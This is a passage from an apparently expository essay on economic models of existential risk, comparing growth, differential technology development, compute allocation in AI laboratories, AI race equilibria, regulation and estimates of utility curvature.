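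Their proof does not show how strict the limit should be, which depends on how likely the technology is to be harmful, how bad the harm would be and how much people will learn about it over time. Looking back from June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger AI systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. But even if those systems had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, by far the most likely outcome would still have been no catastrophe.

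## The view that policy should steer which technologies come first

A speed limit changes how quickly society scales up a technology, but policy can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In the same decade, scientists might invent both a method for making viruses more contagious and a vaccine that works against any virus. Which comes first matters a great deal to the people living through that decade, but a single technology index records only that technology has advanced.

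### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposed a strategy based on this idea in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He argued that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangers of other technologies. The strategy does not require stopping any invention permanently, which Ord thinks may be too difficult. The protection only needs to arrive before the danger or soon after it.

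Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 20 years and creates a hazard of 0.2% a year, until a protective technology removes that hazard 30 years later. The table shows how changes in the speed of research affect the chance of catastrophe.

| Change in research | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 50 | 5.8% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 40 | Year 100 | 11.3% |
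| Everything twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 25 | 3.0% |
| Only dangerous research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 50 | 7.7% |
| Only protective research twice as fast | Year 20 | Year 25 | 1.0% |

Speeding everything up helps in this example because society spends less time exposed. Speeding up protective research alone helps much more, and speeding up dangerous research alone makes matters worse.

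The researcher Paul Christiano has another reason for thinking that the order of inventions matters more than speed for the far future. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, so growing faster now matters less for the far future than for the next few decades. But speed can still affect whether anyone survives to see that future, as the state-risk argument shows.

Steering is harder than it looks in the table, because people have to know in advance which research is dangerous. People also cannot develop some kinds of protection until the danger exists. If nobody can develop a defence against a particular weapon until someone has invented it, protection in the example cannot arrive before year 20.

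### Dividing researchers between consumption and safety

Economists have modelled the direction of research by dividing people between two sectors. In the richer model in Jones's *Life and Growth*, one sector produces ordinary goods and ideas for making them, and the other produces goods that reduce each person's risk of death and ideas for making those. Jones finds that if γ is far enough above 1, people and research shift towards the lifesaving sector as society grows richer, and consumption grows more slowly than it could.

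Aschenbrenner (2020) adapts this approach to existential risk. The equations and numbers here come from the September 2019 draft, in which Aschenbrenner describes the model as a formal version of Bostrom's idea. Workers and scientists can each serve either consumption or safety. Safety goods include pollution control, arms treaties and equipment that keeps engineered viruses inside laboratories. The hazard rate is

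δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−θ)

where C is total consumption and H is the total production of safety goods. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by ε%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by θ%. (Aschenbrenner writes β for θ, but it is not the same as the policy elasticity β.)

Aschenbrenner uses totals, whereas Jones uses amounts per person. The danger from climate change, for example, depends on the world's total emissions. Population growth therefore raises the hazard rate even if consumption per person stays the same. It also speeds up research, because a larger population has more scientists.

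### Whether risk rises with scale

If the shares of workers and scientists in each sector never change, consumption and safety goods eventually grow at the same rate. Each 1% of growth in both then changes the hazard rate by (ε − θ)%. Aschenbrenner calls ε − θ the scale effect.

When ε is below θ, the hazard rate falls as the economy grows, even if nobody pays more attention to safety. When ε is above θ, the hazard rate rises unless people move into the safety sector. How much this can help depends on research. Let ψ be the long-run ratio of growth in output per person to population growth. It is high when extra scientists keep producing useful ideas and low when ideas quickly get harder to find.

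Now imagine that nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. If the population grows at a rate n, total consumption grows at n and safety goods grow at n + ψn. The hazard rate therefore grows at

εn − θ(n + ψn) = (ε − θ)n − θψn

This is negative only if (ε − θ)/θ is below ψ. The table shows the result when θ is 0.3, ψ is 1 and the population grows by 1% a year.

| ε | Yearly change in hazard rate, fixed shares | Yearly change, nearly everyone working on safety |
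|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| 0.4 | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 0.7 | +0.8% | +0.1% |

In the bottom row, safety research cannot keep up with the growing scale of the economy, however many people do it. Aschenbrenner finds that catastrophe is inevitable in this case. Halting population growth would help only temporarily, because safety technology would eventually stop improving too and the hazard rate would stay high. Society could keep lowering the hazard rate by consuming less and less, but consumption would eventually fall so low that life would be worse than death.

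### Why labour moves to safety, and when it moves too slowly

In the 2019 simulation, γ is 1.5 and a year of life today is worth about four times a year's consumption. With the same utility function, a year of life is worth about 6.5 times a year's consumption once people are twice as rich, and 10 times once they are four times as rich. People therefore become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer.

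Let V be the value of civilization measured in years of current consumption. Making 1% more safety goods brings a benefit worth θδV% of a year's consumption. Making 1% more consumption goods brings a benefit of 1%, less εδV% for the extra danger. The planner divides workers in proportion to these benefits:

safety workers / consumption workers = θδV / (1 − εδV)

The simulation sets ε to 0.4 and θ to 0.3. With about 5% of workers in safety today, these values imply that δV is about 0.16. If δV doubled, the share in safety would rise to about 10%. If δV approached 2.5, further consumption would do almost as much harm as good, and nearly everyone would work on safety.

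Labour also has to move out of consumption fast enough. With these values of ε and θ, population growth of 1% a year and ψ at 1, the hazard rate stays constant if the shares of workers and scientists in consumption both fall by 0.25% a year. When γ is 1.5, these shares eventually fall by about 0.39% a year. The hazard rate then falls by 0.11% a year, so survival is possible.

When γ is 1 or less, growing wealth does not raise the value of life enough to move labour into safety faster than the break-even pace of 0.25% a year. Labour still moves at that pace because the hazard rate would otherwise keep rising. Aschenbrenner concludes that catastrophe eventually happens in this case. If ε is below θ, survival is possible even if γ is low and labour moves out of safety, because growth itself makes society safer.

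The simulated planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises for some time and then falls over hundreds of years. The chance of surviving forever is 19.3%, compared with 65% in the 2024 simulation. Neither figure is a forecast, because Aschenbrenner chose many of the parameters for illustration.

Aschenbrenner uses this model to argue for faster growth, even though the planner in it can steer research. If the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years, the chance of survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%. A larger population brings more scientists to both sectors and makes people richer sooner, which draws labour into safety earlier.

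### Which objections the later model answers

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the 2020 model with help from Trammell, who had supervised the paper. They judged that its detailed conclusions should change people's views only slightly. They were more confident that making people richer raises the amount society would ideally spend on existential safety.

Their strongest objection is that ε and θ may change. Safety technology might achieve little now but become very effective later, perhaps with the help of mature AI. Someone who measured today's values and assumed they would last could wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. Society could also lower ε by switching to safer goods. In the extreme case, it could ban all advanced technologies and move resources from luxuries into protection. It is therefore hard to believe that catastrophe would be inevitable even with perfect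 coordination.

Snodin and Holness-Tofts also take seriously an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that more people can usefully work at the same time on building unsafe AI than on making AI safe. If the output of unsafe AI research grew in proportion to the number of researchers, while the output of safety research grew with the square root, ten times as many researchers in each field would produce ten times as much unsafe AI research but only about three times as much safety research. Faster growth could therefore make AI more dangerous even if both fields expanded equally. Holness-Tofts suggested testing this by giving the two sectors different returns to extra researchers.

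The table compares some of their verdicts with what Trammell and Aschenbrenner did in the 2024 version.

| Objection to the 2020 model | Verdict | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk may depend on the speed of development | Weak | Adds the speed elasticity, ζ |
| Nearly everyone ends up working on safety | Weak | Still gives up nearly all possible consumption in the basic model |
| Population has to grow forever | Moderately strong | Drops this assumption |
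| Technology itself should affect the hazard rate | Moderately strong | Makes the hazard rate depend on A |
| Society knows how strongly consumption and safety affect risk | Moderately strong | Keeps full knowledge |
| The exponents are fixed | Strong | Allows more general hazard functions in the appendix |
| The order in which technologies arrive matters | Strong | Leaves this outside its results on acceleration |

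Snodin and Holness-Tofts dismissed the objection about speed too quickly. They argued that spending ten times as much on AI need not raise the danger if most of the extra money went into checking the systems. That answer is reasonable for AI that developers can check before using it, but it does not cover an experiment that is dangerous the first time anyone runs it.

They also considered the objection that slower growth would give protective technologies time to catch up, and called it weak. In the 2020 model, slower population growth slows both kinds of research, so it does not change their order. Society can change the order only by moving scientists from one kind of research to the other.

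Holness-Tofts proposed extensions that would make this choice more realistic. Safety technologies might come partly from ordinary research, in which case moving scientists out of it would also lose some protection. People might discover a dangerous product and decide not to make it, while malicious actors made it anyway. Fields such as AI and biotechnology might also need different exponents, so a policy that worked well for one could be useless for another.

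### Dividing computing power in an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory can steer technology by moving computing power between projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model by Carlsmith in which a developer is safe only if the AI it has built so far is less capable than the most capable AI it can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, while other AI research raises the capability of the AI the developer has built.

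Gan models the choice in more detail in the November 2026 paper on frontier compute. At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

In the main scenario, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research receives, so raising that share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only about 36%.

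The fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, described earlier, depends partly on timing. For the same 11.5% cut in services to customers, giving safety research a constant 14.8% of computing power would lower the probability only to 58%. The plan that reaches 51% gives safety research more than a third of all computing power at the start, then reduces its share back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to its final capability. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout, so each AI model arrives on its original date.

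If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%. All these figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%. In the 25% case, Gan assumes that the pause would lower the probability to 10%. Both results therefore depend on the assumption that safety work has a high return.

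The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything, for instance because AI that is still under control helps align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant policy with the same service budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. The extra safety work gives people lasting protection only if something eventually removes the remaining danger.

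### Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power

Taking computing power from capability research instead of from customers gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each model arrives, but customers wait longer for better services. In Gan's main scenario, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the final model by about 0.11 months.

Which source is better depends partly on how much computing power customers can use after the final model arrives. If they can immediately use what capability research no longer needs, delaying the model deprives them of a lot, so it is better to take computing power from customers. If they cannot, delay does less harm, and capability research should contribute too. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all computing power after the final model arrives.

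It also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing power, because taking a percentage point from a larger share causes less delay. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan infers that extra safety work at Anthropic should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's true share could be below the threshold.

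A laboratory may also struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, since safety work can make AI more capable. Gan tests policies that the regulator must choose before knowing whether this happens. With the main service budget and customers able to use all the freed computing power, choosing without this knowledge can raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. If safety work never advances capability, the increase is at most 0.15 points.

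### Why safety comes early in one model and late in the other

Gan's laboratory does most of its extra safety work at the start, while the planners in the growth models do more as society grows richer. Gan traces the difference to assumptions about services, danger and learning.

In the growth models, people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, so they become more willing to give up a share of it. Gan's regulator instead has one budget for lost services and weights those losses equally at every date, apart from ordinary discounting. Customers in this model do not become more willing to give up services as AI improves.

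The danger in Gan's main scenario also lasts only 18 months. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against nearly all of it, while knowledge gained in the last month comes too late to help much. In the growth models, more danger always lies ahead, so later generations can still benefit from new protection.

Learning in the main scenario depends on the share of computing power that safety research receives, not the amount. Because computing power doubles every six months, a 10% share in month 18 uses eight times as much as a 10% share at the start. Customers give up much more, but the research produces no more safety knowledge per month. If learning also grew with the square root of total computing power, this reason to start early would disappear.

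The case for starting early can fail if safety research becomes much more productive when researchers have stronger AI to study. In Gan's main scenario, this could reverse the result only if productivity rose more than about threefold over the 18 months, and even then it might not rise fast enough at the right time.

### Why steering and speed are separate questions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that steering can be valuable. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would. Their results on acceleration are about moving faster along a fixed path, so they do not show that speeding up one dangerous technology is safe.

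Someone can therefore favour more growth overall and still want to delay engineered pathogens, or favour a slower economy but faster vaccine research.

Steering and speed affect each other when a policy meant to delay a dangerous technology also slows other research. The 2024 version advises people concerned about existential risk to support measures that are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress. In the earlier example, if a policy puts protective research ten years ahead of its original schedule but makes all research 20% slower, the danger arrives in year 25 and the protection in year 50, so society is exposed for 25 years instead of 30. If the policy puts protective research only five years ahead, the protection arrives in year 56 and the exposure lasts 31 years.

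## The view that real policy will fall short

Steering research and tightening safety rules both require competent policymakers. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model never makes a mistake, and Shulman and Thornley doubt that real governments come close. Poor policy makes any society less safe, but it would justify slowing technology down only if it made a fast-growing society less safe than a slow-growing one.

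### Safety that follows the calendar

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a counterexample to their own result. It is the case mentioned earlier, where policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule:

δ = A / (1+t)²

If technology grows like (1+t)^k, cumulative risk is

X = ∫₀^∞ (1+t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1−k)

as long as k is below 1. At 1 or above, cumulative risk is infinite.

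| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Here, a society that never advances has the best chance of survival. Faster growth still means less time at each technology level, but society now reaches each level before the protection is ready.

Real safety measures probably follow a mixture of calendar and technology. Treaties take years to negotiate however fast laboratories work, while a richer society can pay for more monitoring. As an illustration, let

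δ = A^(α−βη) / (1+t)^c

where c measures how fast protection improves by itself, and η covers only the tightening that technology brings about. Faster growth raises A at every later date. If η is above the break-even value, α/β, the exponent on A is negative and faster growth lowers the hazard at every date, whatever c is. If η is below α/β, faster growth raises the hazard at every date. The counterexample therefore depends on policy that responds too weakly to technology. Some calendar-driven protection does no harm to the case for growth.

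### Counting only part of what is at stake

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's constant-elasticity model can also show what happens when policy responds badly. The cases of undervaluation, delay and weak response below are illustrations that use their simulation's parameters but do not come from the paper.

Once the planner starts making sacrifices, x is proportional to v^(−1/(β+γ−1)), where v is the value of civilization. Suppose a decision-maker counts only a share s of that value. In the long run, this multiplies the hazard rate by

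s^(−β/(β+γ−1))

With s at 1/4, β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the hazard rate is about three times as high as in the planner's society. It still falls by 0.4% a year, so this society always reaches a given hazard rate nearly 280 years later than the planner's.

The decision-maker also starts later. The hazard rate peaks just before year 150 at about 0.45%, instead of around year 100 at 0.18%. The chance of surviving forever, counted from year 75, drops from 65% to about 31%.

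Yet lax policy strengthens the case for growth. Policy at each technology level does not depend on the date, so moving through the levels twice as fast still halves the remaining cumulative risk. That would raise the chance of survival from 31% to about 56%, a larger gain than the planner's society would get from the same acceleration.

A share of 1/4 could arise, for example, if four equal countries each controlled a quarter of the hazard and cared only about their own people. Each would bear the full cost of its own safety measures but count only a quarter of the benefit. A government that believed the hazard was a quarter of its true level would make the same choice, because policy depends on the hazard multiplied by the value at stake.

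### Policy that arrives late

Now suppose policy is always what the planner would have chosen L years ago. At a steady growth rate g, the delay multiplies the hazard rate by

e^(βηgL)

With η at 0.6, a ten-year delay raises the hazard rate by 27% at 2% growth. At 30% growth, it multiplies the hazard rate by about 37, because technology improves twentyfold in those ten years. The effect reaches its full size ten years after the planner would have started to act, because until then the society with delayed policy gives up nothing for safety and cannot become any laxer.

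Faster growth thus shortens the time at each technology level but makes policy more out of date. The risk at each level is proportional to e^(βηgL)/g, which is lowest when

g = 1/(βηL)

| Growth rate | Effect of a ten-year delay on the hazard rate | Risk at each technology level, relative to 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ×1.27 | ×1 |
| 4% | ×1.6 | ×0.64 |
| 8% | ×2.6 | ×0.51 |
| 15% | ×6 | ×0.63 |
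| 30% | ×37 | ×1.9 |

The safest growth rate is about 8% if policy is delayed by ten years and 3% if it is delayed by thirty. So the argument for faster growth still holds with a ten-year delay at the growth rates rich countries have had. It could fail if AI or something else made growth many times faster and legislatures acted no faster than they do now.

Late policy still brings the hazard rate down eventually at any steady growth rate, but it may not if the growth rate itself keeps rising. With a ten-year delay and these parameters, the hazard rate rises without limit if the growth rate doubles more often than about every 38 years, because policy then keeps falling further behind.

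### A response that stays too weak

The result reverses if η stays below α/β for good. With α at 1, β at 2 and η at 0.4, each 1% rise in technology raises the hazard rate by 0.2%. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, faster growth brings the end closer:

| Growth rate | Years until the chance of survival falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 693 |
| 2% | 332 |
| 4% | 235 |
| 10% | 135 |

Catastrophe is certain in every row, including the first. Stagnation only delays it, which is worthwhile if someone might use the extra time to repair the policy.

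Undervaluation can turn into this kind of failure if it gets worse as technology advances. In the model, the hazard rate stops falling if the share s drops by more than

(β−α)(γ−1)/β

percent for each 1% rise in technology, or 0.25% with the simulation's parameters. Suppose that s is one divided by the number of independent countries or companies that can endanger everyone. At 2% growth, the hazard rate then rises in the long run if that number doubles more often than about every 139 years. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one in 1945 to nine today, so a dangerous technology can clearly spread faster than that. The margin by which the planner's response beats break-even is thin, and a gradual spread of dangerous capabilities could use it up.

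### Why rivals may race towards a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), is especially pessimistic about rivalry. It argues that because a catastrophe would strike both sides, the risk cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, so each decides based on its fear of coming second. This reasoning works only if a side's own restraint makes little difference to the danger, and whether that is true depends on who is ahead.

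*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of AI safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. The leader alone determines how far development has outrun safety, so its restraint matters a great deal.

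Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh write α and β for these two effects, which are unrelated to the technology and policy elasticities. To avoid confusion, let a be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's full-speed development lowers it, and q the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed.

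Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate a − b, but they face a hazard λ. (When the hazard increases with the distance above the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.) If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at q(a − b), but they face no hazard. Racing together is therefore more profitable when λ is below (1−q)(a−b).

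A firm whose rival always races faces a different choice. If it slows down, its rival's capability keeps growing, so it gives up (1−q)a of its own profit growth and gets nothing back. It will slow down alone only if λ is above (1−q)a. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two values separate three outcomes, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by leaving:

| Hazard when racing, λ | Equilibrium |
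|---|---|
| Below (1−q)(a−b) | Racing, and no lasting agreement to keep pace with safety |
| Between the two values | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1−q)a | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

One of their numerical examples is easier to picture if its unit of time is a decade. Then a is 20% a year, b is 10%, the discount rate is 30% and safety advances at half of full speed, so the two cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. The hazard is equivalent to 9% a year. If the firms start level at the threshold, each would earn the equivalent of 4.0 years of current profits from pacing and about 3.4 from racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms can therefore end up racing even though both would prefer to pace.

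Below the lower cutoff, the firms race because racing is more profitable even for the two of them together, not because of any such misunderstanding. With these numbers, they would accept any hazard under 5% a year, a limit more than 25 times the peak hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses.

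Higher hazards favour pacing, so a partial safety improvement could increase risk. If a new safeguard cut the hazard of racing from 9% to 4% a year in the example, firms that had been pacing at no risk would start to race at 4%. Faster progress of the safety threshold avoids this problem because it lowers what a firm can gain by running ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that it makes pacing possible in more cases.

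Firms also have to start pacing before development gets too far above the safety threshold. Past that point, the leader would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing, even where pacing from the threshold would have been an equilibrium.

### Hidden progress

Pacing often relies on the threat that if one firm does not keep to the safe speed, the other will start racing. This threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment.

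During that time, a firm can race without its rival noticing, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that it will keep. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the delay. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is possible with any delay. In between, pacing is possible only up to some maximum delay.

With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest delay of about six years at a hazard of 9% a year, but less than eleven months at 6%. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay, and that firms might benefit from committing to this.

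### More rivals and a prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a commercial prize and more competitors. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard enough.

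If one rule binds every laboratory, delay costs them only the discount rate, r, because one of them will win the prize in any case. A laboratory acting alone counts just 1/N of the hazard it causes and also loses ground in the contest. The reduction in hazard that it requires per month of delay is

N·r + κ(N−1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, the requirement is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Ignoring other laboratories' losses accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and the contest for the other 7.5.

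| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to AI that outperforms top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability research, and took the 75% from the scenario mentioned earlier. The table therefore illustrates how the parts of the model interact and does not measure the danger from competition. The extremely low research share under a common rule is also calculated without counting what customers would lose by waiting.

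When safety research gets better, Gan's laboratories use part of the improvement to go faster. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it "may as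 well participate" and hope to win.

This bears on the argument that greater wealth increases safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but that the effect on safety changes direction at the critical market size. Extra resources can leave room for more safety work when there are few firms, but firms spend them on racing when there are many. Greater wealth can therefore lower the danger in one market and raise it in another, even if people's preferences are the same in both.

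The two models disagree somewhat about whether one firm can lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when a firm convincingly commits to more caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With the main parameters, rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. Gan finds that a common rule achieves much more. The disagreement matters for voluntary pledges, because a firm that makes one sacrifices little if others follow but a great deal if they do not.

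### What markets and taxes can do

Competition can encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money and its reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits.

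The model's provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The reason competition helps does not apply to them, because a more careful firm cannot win customers after an extinction. Markets may still provide some protection incidentally, if work on everyday failures also makes the worst ones less likely.

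The textbook remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that such taxes generally fail when developers are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Suppose releasing an AI system would earn its developer 10, and would do harm worth 100 if the system went wrong. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, and the developer thinks it is 2%. If the developer must pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to pay 2 and releases the system, although the regulator expects harm of 20.

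Charging ten times the harm would stop this developer. But it would also stop a more realistic developer from releasing a system with a 5% chance of going wrong, even though that system is worth having because its expected harm is 5 and its gain is 10. The regulator cannot choose the right multiple without knowing what each developer believes. Extinction poses a more basic problem, because nobody would be left to collect the tax.

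Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator decide directly. It either permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users, then allows or forbids wider release based on the results. In the paper's first version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and when tests were cheap they combined compulsory testing with liability for harm. The later procedure avoids the developer's optimism but still relies on the regulator's judgment. Like the trials discussed earlier, it also works only if the harm from a test is survivable.

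### How severe, and how lasting?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if there is "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich and cautious sooner. Policy need not be good now, as long as it eventually balances consumption against safety as the planner would.

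A last example using their simulation gives a rough idea of how long is long enough. Suppose that from year 75 society gives up nothing for safety, whatever happens to technology, until a reform on a fixed date. After the reform, society follows the planner's policy and technology grows by 2% a year. The table shows the chance of surviving forever for different growth rates before the reform.

| Growth before the reform | Reform after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
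|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 62% | 59% |
| 1% | 64% | 63% | 59% |
| 2% | 65% | 64% | 54% |
| 4% | 67% | 64% | 20% |

If reform takes 25 years, faster growth is safer. At 2% growth the planner would not have acted in that time anyway. If reform takes 50 years, the growth rate hardly matters, because the extra danger before the reform cancels the benefit of being further along afterwards. If reform takes 100 years, rapid growth is disastrous, and even ordinary growth is worse than none. On these numbers, the reply works well if policy is completely neglected for a few decades, but it fails if the neglect lasts a century or if technology advances as far in a shorter period.

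The fixed date is essential. If reform instead comes when society reaches a certain level of wealth, growth brings it closer, and the time-saving argument applies again. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds, for example, that if racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop, though the outcome is often still inefficient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms never reach that point because an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to a rich firm as to a poor one. People with γ above 1 value extra consumption much less as they get richer, but shareholders who own a small part of many companies may still want each company to maximize profits. Whether rivalry is a lasting failure therefore depends partly on whether voters or investors decide when to stop.

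Rivalry also gives a reason to slow down that is missing from the planner's model. Suppose that everything, including safety, moves at half speed in Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard of 9% a year above the threshold. Racing then adds half as much to profit growth, so the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. Permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep pace with safety instead. At a hazard of 2% a year, however, the firms would still race after the same slowdown, and they would spend longer at each dangerous level.

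In Gan's model, slowing a three-way race greatly reduces the danger, but only because safety knowledge builds up month by month while the laboratories wait. This is another form of the fixed calendar in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. If safety research achieved nothing, the laboratories would not slow down at all, whether racing or following a common rule.

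## How large the elasticities are

The examples so far mostly use γ = 1.5, β = 2 and α = 1. Economists have estimated γ many times, though not from decisions about extinction. Estimates of β depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, and nobody has measured α.

### Estimates of the curvature of utility

Long-term survival on the planner's path is possible only if γ is above 1, which puts an upper limit on utility. According to Jones's slides from July 2025, people with a γ of 1 would accept a one-time 33% risk that AI kills everyone in return for 10% growth, while people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of 2% or less.

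In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite three studies, each of a different kind of behaviour, as evidence that γ is above 1.

People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption, so they hardly postpone spending when interest rates rise. Robert Hall (1988) found that a one-point rise in the expected interest rate probably raises consumption growth by little more than 0.1 points, if at all. In the standard utility function, this response equals 1/γ, which would put γ at around 10 or higher.

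Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and it takes a very high γ to explain the whole difference as a reward for risk. Deborah Lucas (1994) found that uninsured swings in people's incomes do little to solve this puzzle, because people can smooth their consumption by trading assets.

Raj Chetty (2006) estimated γ from labour supply. If extra consumption lost its value quickly, people would work much less when their wages rose. They do not, and Chetty concluded that γ is at most about 2, with a central estimate near 1. The threshold is also 1, so this study gives little support for a value above it.

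Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) later reviewed about a thousand estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' preference for striking results, they estimated the average at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2. They prefer values above 1 because most of the estimates they cite are in that range.

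It is unclear whether any of these numbers apply to extinction. The utility function uses one parameter for both people's dislike of uneven consumption and their dislike of gambles. Growiec and Prettner warn that humanity's willingness to risk its own existence may differ from both. They cite an evolutionary argument that people should dislike a risk that strikes everyone at once more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. But the few people who decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology may be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner represent this possibility with a γ of 1 or less.

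The studies also cover people at consumption levels close to today's, but the survival result depends on γ staying above 1 however rich people become. On the planner's simulated path, consumption rises about 17-fold in a little over three centuries.

### How the value of life rises with income

The value people put on their own lives provides another test. Let r be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the models' utility function, r equals u(C)/C^(1−γ). A 1% rise in consumption then raises the value of a year of life, measured in goods, by about

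γ + 1/r percent

The first term arises because each unit of consumption matters less to richer people, and the second because life becomes more enjoyable. With r between 4 and 5, as above, γ is above 1 only if the value of life rises by more than 1.2% to 1.25% for each 1% rise in income.

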